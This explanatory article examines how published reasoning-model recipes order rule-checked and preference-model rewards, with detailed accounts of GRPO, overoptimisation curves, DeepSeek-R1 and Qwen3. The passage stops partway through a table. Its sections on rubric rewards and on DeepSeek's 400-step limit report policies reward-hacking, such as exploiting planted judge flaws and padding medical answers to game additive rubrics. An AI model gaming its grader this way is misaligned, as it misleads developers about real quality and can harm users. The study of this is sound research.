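# The order of rule-checked and preference rewards in published reasoning-model training recipes

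## What are the two kinds of reward, and why would their order matter?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually through a chain of stages, each with its own data and measure of success. In some stages, a program checks whether an answer is right. In others, a second neural network, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores the answer. Developers who publish their recipes disagree about which of these rewards should come first, and some use both at once.

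The disagreement matters because all the stages adjust the same network, each starting from the previous stage's result, so they don't simply add separate skills.

### The methods and the rewards

Post-training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model needs this step because a freshly pretrained model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2026), gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. SFT uses questions paired with good answers and raises the probability of each token in those answers, without the model generating any answers of its own.

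In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers, something outside the model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. In the literature, the model being trained is the policy, the score is the reward, and one update on a batch of sampled answers is a training step. Steps have no standard size, so step counts from different developers aren't directly comparable.

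A rule-checked reward, which many papers call a verifiable reward, is a score that a program computes. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For a coding task, it runs the code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works correctly. The score is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An RL stage that applies such checks to mathematics, code, science or logic is called reasoning RL. The checks are easy to run but coarse. *PAPO* (2026), a paper on combining checks with finer-grained scores, points out that a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess earn the same score. The checks also can't measure the quality of writing such as a letter of condolence.

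For that kind of task developers use a preference reward. People, or an AI judge standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a number r, such that the chance of answer A beating answer B comes out as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged. RL against such a model is called preference RL or, in most reports, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify, with noisier data than the other methods. The reward model only approximates the judgments of the people whose choices it was trained on. This makes reward hacking possible, in which a policy finds answers that raise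 the score while their quality stays the same or drops.

Some rewards fall between these two kinds. A language model can grade an answer by comparing it with a supplied reference, either the correct answer or an example of a good one. For a short factual question, this is close to a rule check that tolerates loose wording, but for an essay it is closer to a preference judgment. Some developers instead give the judge a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria. In both cases a neural network grades the answer, so the policy may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

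Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses preference pairs without a separate reward model or an RL loop. For each pair it minimises

−log σ( λ log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − λ log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ the same S-shaped function as in the formula above, and λ a constant that the developer sets. In words: make the preferred answer more likely than it used to be, by a wider margin than the rejected one. The pairs usually exist before training starts, so the model learns from answers that it might no longer write.

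### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much of the RL in reasoning-model training runs on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One update goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek sampled 64; groups of 8 or 16 are now conventional.
2. A checker or a reward model scores every answer, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
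3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. Every token in an answer takes on that answer's advantage. The optimiser makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, and a clip removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one go.
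5. A penalty holds the policy near a reference copy of itself. Some developers leave this out.

PPO, the older method, trains an extra network about as large as the policy to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. Step 3 works the same way wherever the scores come from, and DeepSeek's original runs used a reward model, though it was trained on correctness labels. *DeepSeekMath* describes within-group comparison as particularly well suited to reward models because they also learn from comparisons.

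Step 3 has a problem that four answers per prompt are enough to show. Suppose a checker passes two of four solutions to a mathematics problem, while a reward model gives four replies to a chat prompt nearly equal scores.

| Answer | Mathematics reward | Chat reward | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.1 | +1 |

The mathematics rewards have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the chat rewards have an average of 3.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this tenfold difference in spread, so the advantages are identical. Yet by the reward model's own formula, a gap of 0.1 between two chat replies means only a 52.5% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scored one. The update pushes for that reply as hard as it pushes for a right answer over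 a wrong one. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 for mathematics and ±0.05 for chat, which keeps the tenfold difference.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated each score as true quality plus noise and showed that this division magnifies the noise when it is large relative to the real differences within a group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 chat prompts against a reward model, with and without the division. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, was 48.7% with the division and 52.6% without it. On a set of creative-writing prompts, the win rate was 61.1% with it and 68.1% without. The division made little difference on mathematics with 0/1 rewards, as their analysis predicts for a reward without noise.

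The same problem has appeared in neighbouring areas. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), on image generation, coined the term "illusory advantage" for near-equal scores that normalisation inflates until the policy starts hacking them. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on training agents, proves that the unavoidable noise in an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. But the effect isn't always ruinous. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, a recommendation that one person in 40 had named could earn the same advantage as one that all 40 had named. One such training run broke down after about 850 steps. Another, on a different model and with a control on answer length, trained normally, and the study treats the inflated vote as a worst case. The table above is also best read as showing what the formula permits.

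A rule-checked stage also tends to lose its training signal as the model masters its problems. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the chance of such a group as pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ, where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt and G is the group size. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, this means 44% of groups of eight provide no signal. In one run in *PAPO*, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved. A reward model with decimal scores almost never produces an exact tie, so a preference stage keeps updating the model at full strength however alike the replies have become. The developers therefore have to decide when to stop it.

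### The overoptimisation curve

The classic evidence on when to stop training against a reward model comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's verdicts on pairs of answers. They then trained a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used to train the policy. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

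To measure how far a policy had travelled they used the KL divergence from the starting model. Sample answers from the trained model, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the trained model than under the original, and average: that is the KL divergence. With d as its square root, the gold score under RL followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α governs how quickly real quality improves at the outset and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The peak takes one line of calculus. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the best distance is

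d* = exp(α/β − 1).

The slope keeps falling as d grows, so this point is a maximum. Putting d* back into the formula gives a gain of βd*.

With invented coefficients of α = 1.0 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. At twice that distance the gain has shrunk to 1.1, and at a distance of 12.2 it is zero, so training has produced no net improvement. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.3, the peak moves out to 10.3, more than twice as far. In the real experiments, larger reward models did have a smaller β, while α hardly changed.

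Another of their measurements links the curve to stage length. With no penalty holding the policy back, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and the curve's horizontal axis can be read as training time. A policy at x times the best distance keeps x(1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are. If the peak falls at step 500 (another invented number), stopping at step 250 keeps 85% of the gain, running on to step 1,000 keeps 61%, and by about step 1,360 the gain is gone. Stopping early loses much less of the gain than overrunning by the same factor, and nobody can see where the peak is outside a laboratory set-up with a gold model, which is a decent argument for keeping preference stages short.

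Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. They trained with PPO on models of the GPT-3 generation, and they measured "true" quality with a neural network. They also found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It slowed the model's movement away from its starting point without improving the gold score at any given distance, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

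Later work has kept the general shape but revised much else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, so developers who choose DPO to avoid having a reward model do not avoid overoptimisation. But a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, which suggests that the evidence for a hump-shaped curve is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term.

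The 2022 work gave no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, for a simplified model of the problem, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, because optimizing beyond that point adds no gain and only exploits errors. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested in the paper, raises the maximum gain by about 40%.

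Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model in their experiments, and the predicted form fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. Results from the smallest proxy models could not distinguish √log M from log M. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and involved no RL training, so the result can help estimate how much data a preference stage can rely on, but it does not give a number of training steps.

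### Reward hacking under rubrics

Recent work on rubric rewards is more useful for step counts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a judge that scored answers against a rubric. The judge added a bonus whenever an answer showed a chosen irrelevant trait, such as praising itself or using particular words. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, in eight settings, covering four traits on each of two datasets.

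The policy learned to hack the bonus in six settings but not in two others. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and it began earlier for traits that already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following data, the favoured words took over from step 116 and self-praise from step 478. Whether a 200-step run would have ended before hacking began therefore depends on the judge's flaws, which a developer doesn't usually know.

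*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a failure that arose without a planted flaw. The same Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions, with a judge that awarded points for each criterion and added them up. Over 300 steps, the model's coverage of the rubric criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and never used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The paper's explanation is that adding up points lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one, so a reminder to drink water can offset the lack of advice to go to hospital. When the researchers grouped the criteria and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8. Cutting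 the answers' length by 42% barely changed that score.

Even a short training stage can do serious harm. In a repeat of the medical runs, the physicians' score dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end, so over 60% of the drop came in the first sixth of training. A KL penalty helped only by nearly stopping learning, much as in 2022. With the same kind of additive reward, however, the equivalent score fell by only 7.1 points in dialogue and rose by 16.0 in writing. What is rewarded seems to matter at least as much as how long the policy trains on it. DeepSeek also encountered reward hacking while training R1.

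### Why order could matter apart from length

A later training stage can erase some of what a model learned in an earlier one. *DeepSeekMath* reports an example, though it comes from pretraining a small model of 1.3 billion parameters. After 400 billion tokens of code, the model passed 40.0% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. After a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics, it passed 17.0%. When DeepSeek mixed the code and mathematics into one stage, the model passed 39.4%, but it did worse on school-level word problems without tools, scoring 17.6% against 21.9% for code followed by mathematics.

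RL seems to do less damage than SFT to what a model already knows. Lambert reviews an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on street navigation, in which the test changed the form of the commands from compass directions to left and right. The untrained model got 80.8% of steps right. After RL on compass directions it got 91.8%, and after SFT on the same task it got 1.3%. Lambert also covers Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that the amount a model forgets tracks its KL divergence from where it started, closely enough (R² of 0.96) that drift on the new task alone predicts losses on old ones. If that holds across whole recipes, the amount that a later stage erases depends mostly on how far it moves the model. A short preference stage could then follow a long reasoning stage and erase little of it. In the reverse order, the long stage could erase more of what the short one taught.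 An SFT stage in between may do more harm than either.

Each stage also affects what the next can learn from, since RL can only reward answers that the policy writes. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, Bay and Yearick's formula implies that two-thirds of its groups of eight answers are all right or all wrong, and so give RL no contrast to learn from. If an earlier stage raises the success rate to 50%, that share falls below 1%, but at 95% it returns to two-thirds. An earlier stage can also reduce the variety of answers. In the chat experiments of Li and colleagues, ordinary GRPO against a reward model cut the number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.3 to 2.1 on a benchmark of variety. This might give reasoning RL fewer different approaches to choose between. They measured that loss on chat, so applying it to mathematics is a guess, but they also found that rewarding variety during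 mathematics training improved accuracy.

The reward model learned from the answers of a particular model at a particular time. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their curve to policies producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were generally better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping. A long reasoning stage could plausibly produce such unfamiliar answers before preference training begins. A program that matches final answers avoids this problem because it accepts a correct answer of 42 whatever the style of the response.

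The obvious fix is to retrain the reward model on fresh answers as the policy changes. The *DeepSeekMath* team did this, mixing in 10% of older data. By the 2022 formula, dividing the distance d that the policy moves equally among k successive reward models adds βd log k to the gain. In the invented example, using two reward models instead of one would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. This estimate seems optimistic, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from one reward model to the next.

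Putting the preference stage last prevents later training from overwriting the style learned in it. But by then the policy may write quite differently from when people compared its answers, which is a reason to put the preference stage early instead.

Published recipes come in three arrangements. "Checks first" means reasoning RL followed by preference training, so the learned reward has the last influence on the model. "Preference first" reverses the order, so any harm or benefit from the learned reward comes before a long period of training on rule-based checks. Few experiments have compared these two orders under equal conditions. The third arrangement is a joint stage, which runs RL on rule-checked and model-scored tasks together. The model then never trains on one kind of task alone, when it could lose what it learned from the other. But under standard GRPO, the mathematics group and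 the chat group from the table can now appear in the same batch and carry equal weight in the same update.

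## How did DeepSeek-R1 confine its preference reward to 400 steps?

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025, is the best-known example of a "checks first" recipe. Its final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used only rule-checked rewards for the first 1,300 steps, then added general prompts and preference rewards for the last 400. The revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives these step counts and explains in one sentence that more steps on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

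The pipeline has four stages that alternate between SFT and RL, starting with SFT. DeepSeek called the checkpoints from the first three stages Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The fourth stage produced R1.

### The cold start

DeepSeek got the examples of long reasoning for the first stage from an earlier model, R1-Zero. It had trained R1-Zero with rule-checked RL alone, without SFT, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted checks, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

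R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek used it to produce training examples. The team sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each of several thousand problems, kept the correct and readable ones, and had DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, clean up the reasoning and closing summaries. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational first-person style. A language model then applied that style to more examples, and annotators checked the output.

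DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the result, which it calls cold-start data, to produce Dev1. Lambert puts the set at more than 100,000 samples, but DeepSeek describes it as thousands. The company says it did this mainly for product reasons, because users find this style of reasoning more engaging. Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME.

### The first RL stage

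From Dev1, DeepSeek ran RL with rule-checked rewards only. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers apiece, or 512 answers. The sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than its most probable next token, was 1. DeepSeek added one reward that R1-Zero had not had, for keeping to a single language:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning).

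In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this term kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores to make the output more readable.

DeepSeek gives no step count for the first RL stage. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a newsletter post from the day after the release, quotes the original paper's only indication of length, "until convergence". The published training times allow a rough guess. On 512 Nvidia H800 chips, R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 took about 80. At R1-Zero's average pace, 80 hours would cover about 4,200 steps, and subtracting the second RL stage leaves about 2,500 for the first. This guess could be well off, because the pace depends on answer length.

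DeepSeek says it used no learned reward at this point because neural reward models are open to hacking during large-scale RL, and retraining them takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. The *DeepSeekMath* team had retrained its reward model a year earlier, but for R1's reasoning tasks the company preferred a reward that didn't need retraining.

### A return to the base model

The second SFT stage used about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples that DeepSeek obtained by rejection sampling, in which Dev2 wrote several answers to each problem and the team kept only the correct ones. For some problems, DeepSeek-V3 judged the answer by comparing it with the known solution, so this stage could include questions that a simple program couldn't mark. The team also discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so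 examples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used for V3.

Of the 804,745 examples, 177,812 were general. These made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, based on the average lengths DeepSeek reports. Their share of tokens was smaller because general answers averaged 1,420 tokens, while mathematics answers averaged 6,094.

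DeepSeek applied this SFT to V3-Base, not to Dev2. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes the stage as fine-tuning the checkpoint from the first RL stage, but DeepSeek's own list of settings gives V3-Base as the starting point for both SFT rounds. The first RL stage therefore contributed only a set of answers, which a fresh copy of V3-Base was trained to imitate. That copy then went through 1,300 steps of RL with rule-checked rewards before the preference reward was introduced, so the preference reward never acted on the network trained in the first RL stage.

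### The second RL stage

For the last stage DeepSeek writes the reward as a sum:

R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language,

where R_reasoning is the rule-checked reward and

R_general = R_reward model + R_format.

Replies to mathematics problems presumably get no reward from the general term, and replies to requests for poems get none from the reasoning term. Interconnects complained in January 2025 that a plain sum means little without the scale of each term, and the revised paper doesn't settle this. GRPO removes differences in scale between questions, but not between the terms for a single question. If the reward model's scores for 16 replies spread over a whole point while their language scores differ by a few hundredths, the reward model's scores determine nearly all of the difference in total reward.

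This stage kept most settings from the first RL stage. The main change was lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7, because DeepSeek found that higher temperatures led to incoherent text in this stage. A lower temperature also makes the 16 answers to each prompt more alike, which for chat prompts could worsen the noise that GRPO introduces when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

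DeepSeek describes the following pool of questions for RL:

| Type | Questions | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Competition code | 17,000 | Hidden test cases |
| Bug fixes from GitHub | 8,000 | Unit tests |
| Science and other STEM | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| Helpfulness | 66,000 | Helpfulness reward model |
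| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Safety reward model |

The pool leaves out mathematical proofs, since a program can't easily tell whether one is correct. On these figures it holds 88,000 reasoning questions and 78,000 general ones, but these totals are uncertain. DeepSeek's summary table lists 17,000 code questions and 66,000 general questions in total, and only the text adds the bug fixes and the harmlessness questions. DeepSeek also reports that R1-Zero's 10,400 steps made 1.6 passes through the data. At 32 questions a step, that implies about 208,000 questions, more than twice the reasoning questions in the table. Either R1-Zero drew on a larger pool or one of the published figures is wrong.

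### The two reward models

DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward model from 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3, rather than human annotators, judged the pairs. It was prompted to write its own answer first, then compare the two candidates for correctness, helpfulness, relevance and concision. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position. DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with a clear margin. It also matched the overall lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward length alone. The reward model has the same architecture as R1, with an added output for the score.

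The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It scores each answer without comparing it to another.

The helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary that follows the reasoning, which DeepSeek says interferes less with how DeepSeek-R1 reasons. The safety reward model scores both the reasoning and the summary, since harmful content could appear in either. Interconnects had asked whether a reward model used in the final stage needs experience with long reasoning traces. DeepSeek avoided this issue for helpfulness by leaving the trace out of what the reward model scores.

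The separation is only partial. Under GRPO, a high-scoring summary also reinforces the thousands of reasoning tokens before it, because they share its advantage. The helpfulness model can't directly reward a style of reasoning, but it can still shift the reasoning towards whatever tends to come before summaries that score well.

### How much preference training fits into 400 steps?

If DeepSeek kept the same batch size, the last 400 steps contained 400 × 32 = 12,800 question draws and 12,800 × 16 = 204,800 answers. The preference reward applied to all of these answers only if every question drawn was a general one. The pool held 78,000 general questions, so at that batch size at least five in six were never drawn.

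The real number is probably much lower, because the reward formula suggests that the batches still included reasoning questions. DeepSeek doesn't report the mix of questions. If it drew them in proportion to the pool, 47% would have been general, or about 6,000 draws and 96,000 answers. Only about 900 of those draws would have concerned harmlessness. By comparison, R1-Zero's training used 332,800 draws.

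The policy had little chance to overfit to particular prompts, but this offers limited protection because a reward model's flaws are usually general, such as scoring confident phrasing too highly, and the policy can discover them on any prompt. A 400-step limit is also not safe in itself. In the planted-flaw experiments of Wang and colleagues, reward hacking sometimes began well before step 400, although their model was far smaller than DeepSeek's and their steps aren't equivalent.

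The step limit was the main safeguard against overoptimisation, because the other constraints on the policy were loose. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy had a coefficient of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the copy with the current policy every 400 steps. If that schedule continued through the final stage, DeepSeek replaced the copy at step 1,600, and for the last 100 steps the penalty measured distance from a model that had already had 300 steps of preference training. DeepSeek also set the clip at 10, so the incentive to raise a token's probability disappeared only once the token had become 11 times as likely. It found that a tighter clip discarded too much of the learning signal.

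### What changed between Dev3 and R1

DeepSeek tested every checkpoint on the same benchmarks. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, is a chat benchmark scored by an AI judge. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions, such as a sentence limit. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test competitive programming, and Codeforces uses a chess-style rating. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. All figures except the Codeforces rating are percentages.

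| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

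In the final stage, the AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points and the ArenaHard score by 16.7. The AIME score rose by 1.7 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem test. DeepSeek describes the gains as large in user preference and marginal in mathematics and code, since earlier stages had already produced most of the improvement in reasoning.

The Codeforces rating doesn't fit that summary. It rose by 283 points in the final stage, more than its combined gain in the first RL stage (153) and the second SFT stage (59). LiveCodeBench, which also tests competition problems, rose by only 1.3 points, and the score on its hardest problems rose from 33.2% to 34.4%. Some of the Codeforces gain may be noise, since the rating is based on ten contests.

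DeepSeek reports no scores for the model at step 1,300, just before the preference reward was added, so the comparison of Dev3 with R1 covers the 1,300 rule-only steps and the 400 mixed steps together. The table would show the same final Codeforces rating of 2,029 whether the rating had reached 2,100 by step 1,300 and the preference reward then lowered it, or had been 1,900 at that point and the last 400 steps raised it.

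The first RL stage gives some indirect evidence, because it also used only rule-checked rewards. AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. If the 1,300 rule-only steps had a similar effect, most of the later 25.5-point and 16.7-point gains must have come from the last 400 steps, which seems the likeliest explanation for the chat benchmarks. The comparison is much less useful for reasoning, where rule-checked steps would be expected to help and the preference reward could have raised or lowered scores.

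Part of the gain on the two benchmarks that improved so much may reflect a better fit to the preferences of AI judges, because the training signal was close in form to the tests. DeepSeek-V3 judged the reward model's training pairs using the prompt format of ArenaHard, one of the two benchmarks. On both benchmarks the judge, a version of GPT-4, saw only the final summary, which is also the only part that the helpfulness model scored. The finished model also did well with human users. On 24 January 2025 it shared first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, in the ranking that corrects for style. But nobody collected such votes for Dev3, so the Arena result doesn't show how much the last stage contributed.

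There is even less evidence on safety, because DeepSeek gives no safety scores for the intermediate checkpoints. On its 1,120 in-house test questions, R1 without an external filter gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. With jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) added to the questions, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. V3 had different post-training throughout, so the gap can't be attributed to R1's short final phase. It does suggest that at most 400 steps with the safety reward weren't enough to make R1 as safe as V3.

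### The evidence for stopping at 400

DeepSeek argues for a short phase because tasks such as writing lack a dependable reward, and it considers large-scale RL on these tasks an open problem. For R1, it used supervised examples to teach them and ran RL on them for only "hundreds of steps".

The scores only partly fit that division of labour, because the final RL stage, which DeepSeek trusted less, produced larger gains than the second SFT stage, at least as measured by AI judges. The SFT stage, with its 178,000 general examples, added 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 2.4 on ArenaHard. The RL stage after it added four times as much on AlpacaEval and seven times as much on ArenaHard.

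The direct evidence of hacking is a single plot in the appendix. In a run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rises while performance on Codeforces problems declines. In the supplement to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the plot covers about 700 steps, and its reward axis goes from 3 to 5. The axis for the share of problems solved goes from 0.28 to 0.36, so the decline is at most about eight percentage points. DeepSeek doesn't say which model this was or whether the run included any rule-checked problems.

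The second omission is more serious because the plot has two possible explanations. In Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curve, the quality that falls is the one the reward model is meant to measure. DeepSeek's plot shows a fall in programming performance, which a helpfulness model for non-reasoning questions was never meant to measure. If the run contained only chat prompts, the model may have forgotten some of its coding skill for lack of practice, even as its chat replies kept improving. The natural remedy would be to mix in coding problems, which DeepSeek's formula suggests it did in the last 400 steps anyway. If the policy was exploiting the reward model, more coding problems wouldn't fix the chat replies, and the phase would have to be short. A plot of human preference against training steps could distinguish these explanations, but DeepSeek didn't publish one.

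The plot doesn't show a boundary at 400 steps either. The text gives no step at which the decline begins, and there is no comparison of runs that stopped at, say, 200, 400 and 800 steps. DeepSeek could have afforded such a comparison. It puts the cost of the whole project at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds roughly $6 million for the base model. At R1-Zero's average pace, another 400 steps would have cost about $8,000. DeepSeek may well have run such tests privately, but on the published evidence, 400 is a cautious choice within "hundreds of steps", and 300 or 600 might have worked as well.

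*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* says the preference reward came last because learned rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. This is plausible, but it is the survey's interpretation. DeepSeek argues that preference training should be brief, but doesn't compare R1 with a version that received the same 400 steps earlier.

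## How do Qwen3, Llama Nemotron and ZAYA1-8B end with preference training?

In the sixteen months after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba, NVIDIA, Tencent and Zyphra all published recipes with the same broad order, training reasoning first and using a preference reward near the end. Their last stages differ a good deal. NVIDIA trained one model for 30 steps against a single reward model, while Alibaba's last stage covers more than 20 kinds of task, some of which a program can check. Alibaba also scored one of its models directly before and after that stage, which DeepSeek didn't do for its 400 preference steps.

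### Qwen3's four stages

Qwen3 is a family of eight open-weight models from Alibaba, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Each can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer straight away (non-thinking mode). *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four post-training stages. Only the two flagships, the 235-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-32B, went through these stages.

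The first stage is a short round of SFT on long reasoning. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science with verified answers or test cases, and dropped any that an older model could solve without reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the same team, wrote the solutions, and the team threw out those that were wrong, repetitive or obviously guessed. It kept the number of examples and training steps low so that the model would learn the form of long reasoning and RL could still improve on it.

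The second stage, reasoning RL, used GRPO on 3,995 problems, each paired with a checker. DeepSeek's pool had more than twenty times as many reasoning questions. The team chose problems that the model hadn't seen in the first stage and that were as hard as possible while still within its reach. The 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps. The team credits the gain to large batches and many sampled answers per problem. It also kept the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token choices are, steady or rising during training.

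In the third stage, another round of SFT adds the non-thinking mode. Alibaba continued from the network that had just finished reasoning RL, whereas DeepSeek had gone back to its base model at this point. The new examples could therefore overwrite what Alibaba's network had learned in RL. To limit this, the team used that same network to generate the thinking examples, running it on the first-stage problems again and keeping only the good answers. The non-thinking examples covered a much wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role-play.

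General RL is the last stage. Its tasks fall into five groups: following instructions, keeping to formats, answering open-ended requests well, using tools over several turns, and specialised jobs such as answering from retrieved documents. Mathematics and competitive programming aren't on that list. Three kinds of reward score the answers:

- Rules, for anything a program can verify, such as whether the model switched modes when told to.
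- A judge with a reference, a role that the team gave to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.
- A reward model trained on human preference data, for requests that have no reference answer.

Only the third is fully a preference reward. Yang and colleagues say that it applies broadly and makes the model more engaging, and that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking.

### What the last two stages cost Qwen3-32B

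Alibaba published scores for Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. The table shows some of the scores for thinking mode. ToolUse and CounterFactQA are in-house benchmarks. ToolUse tests how reliably a model calls tools, and CounterFactQA tests whether it spots questions with a false premise.

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After the second SFT | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
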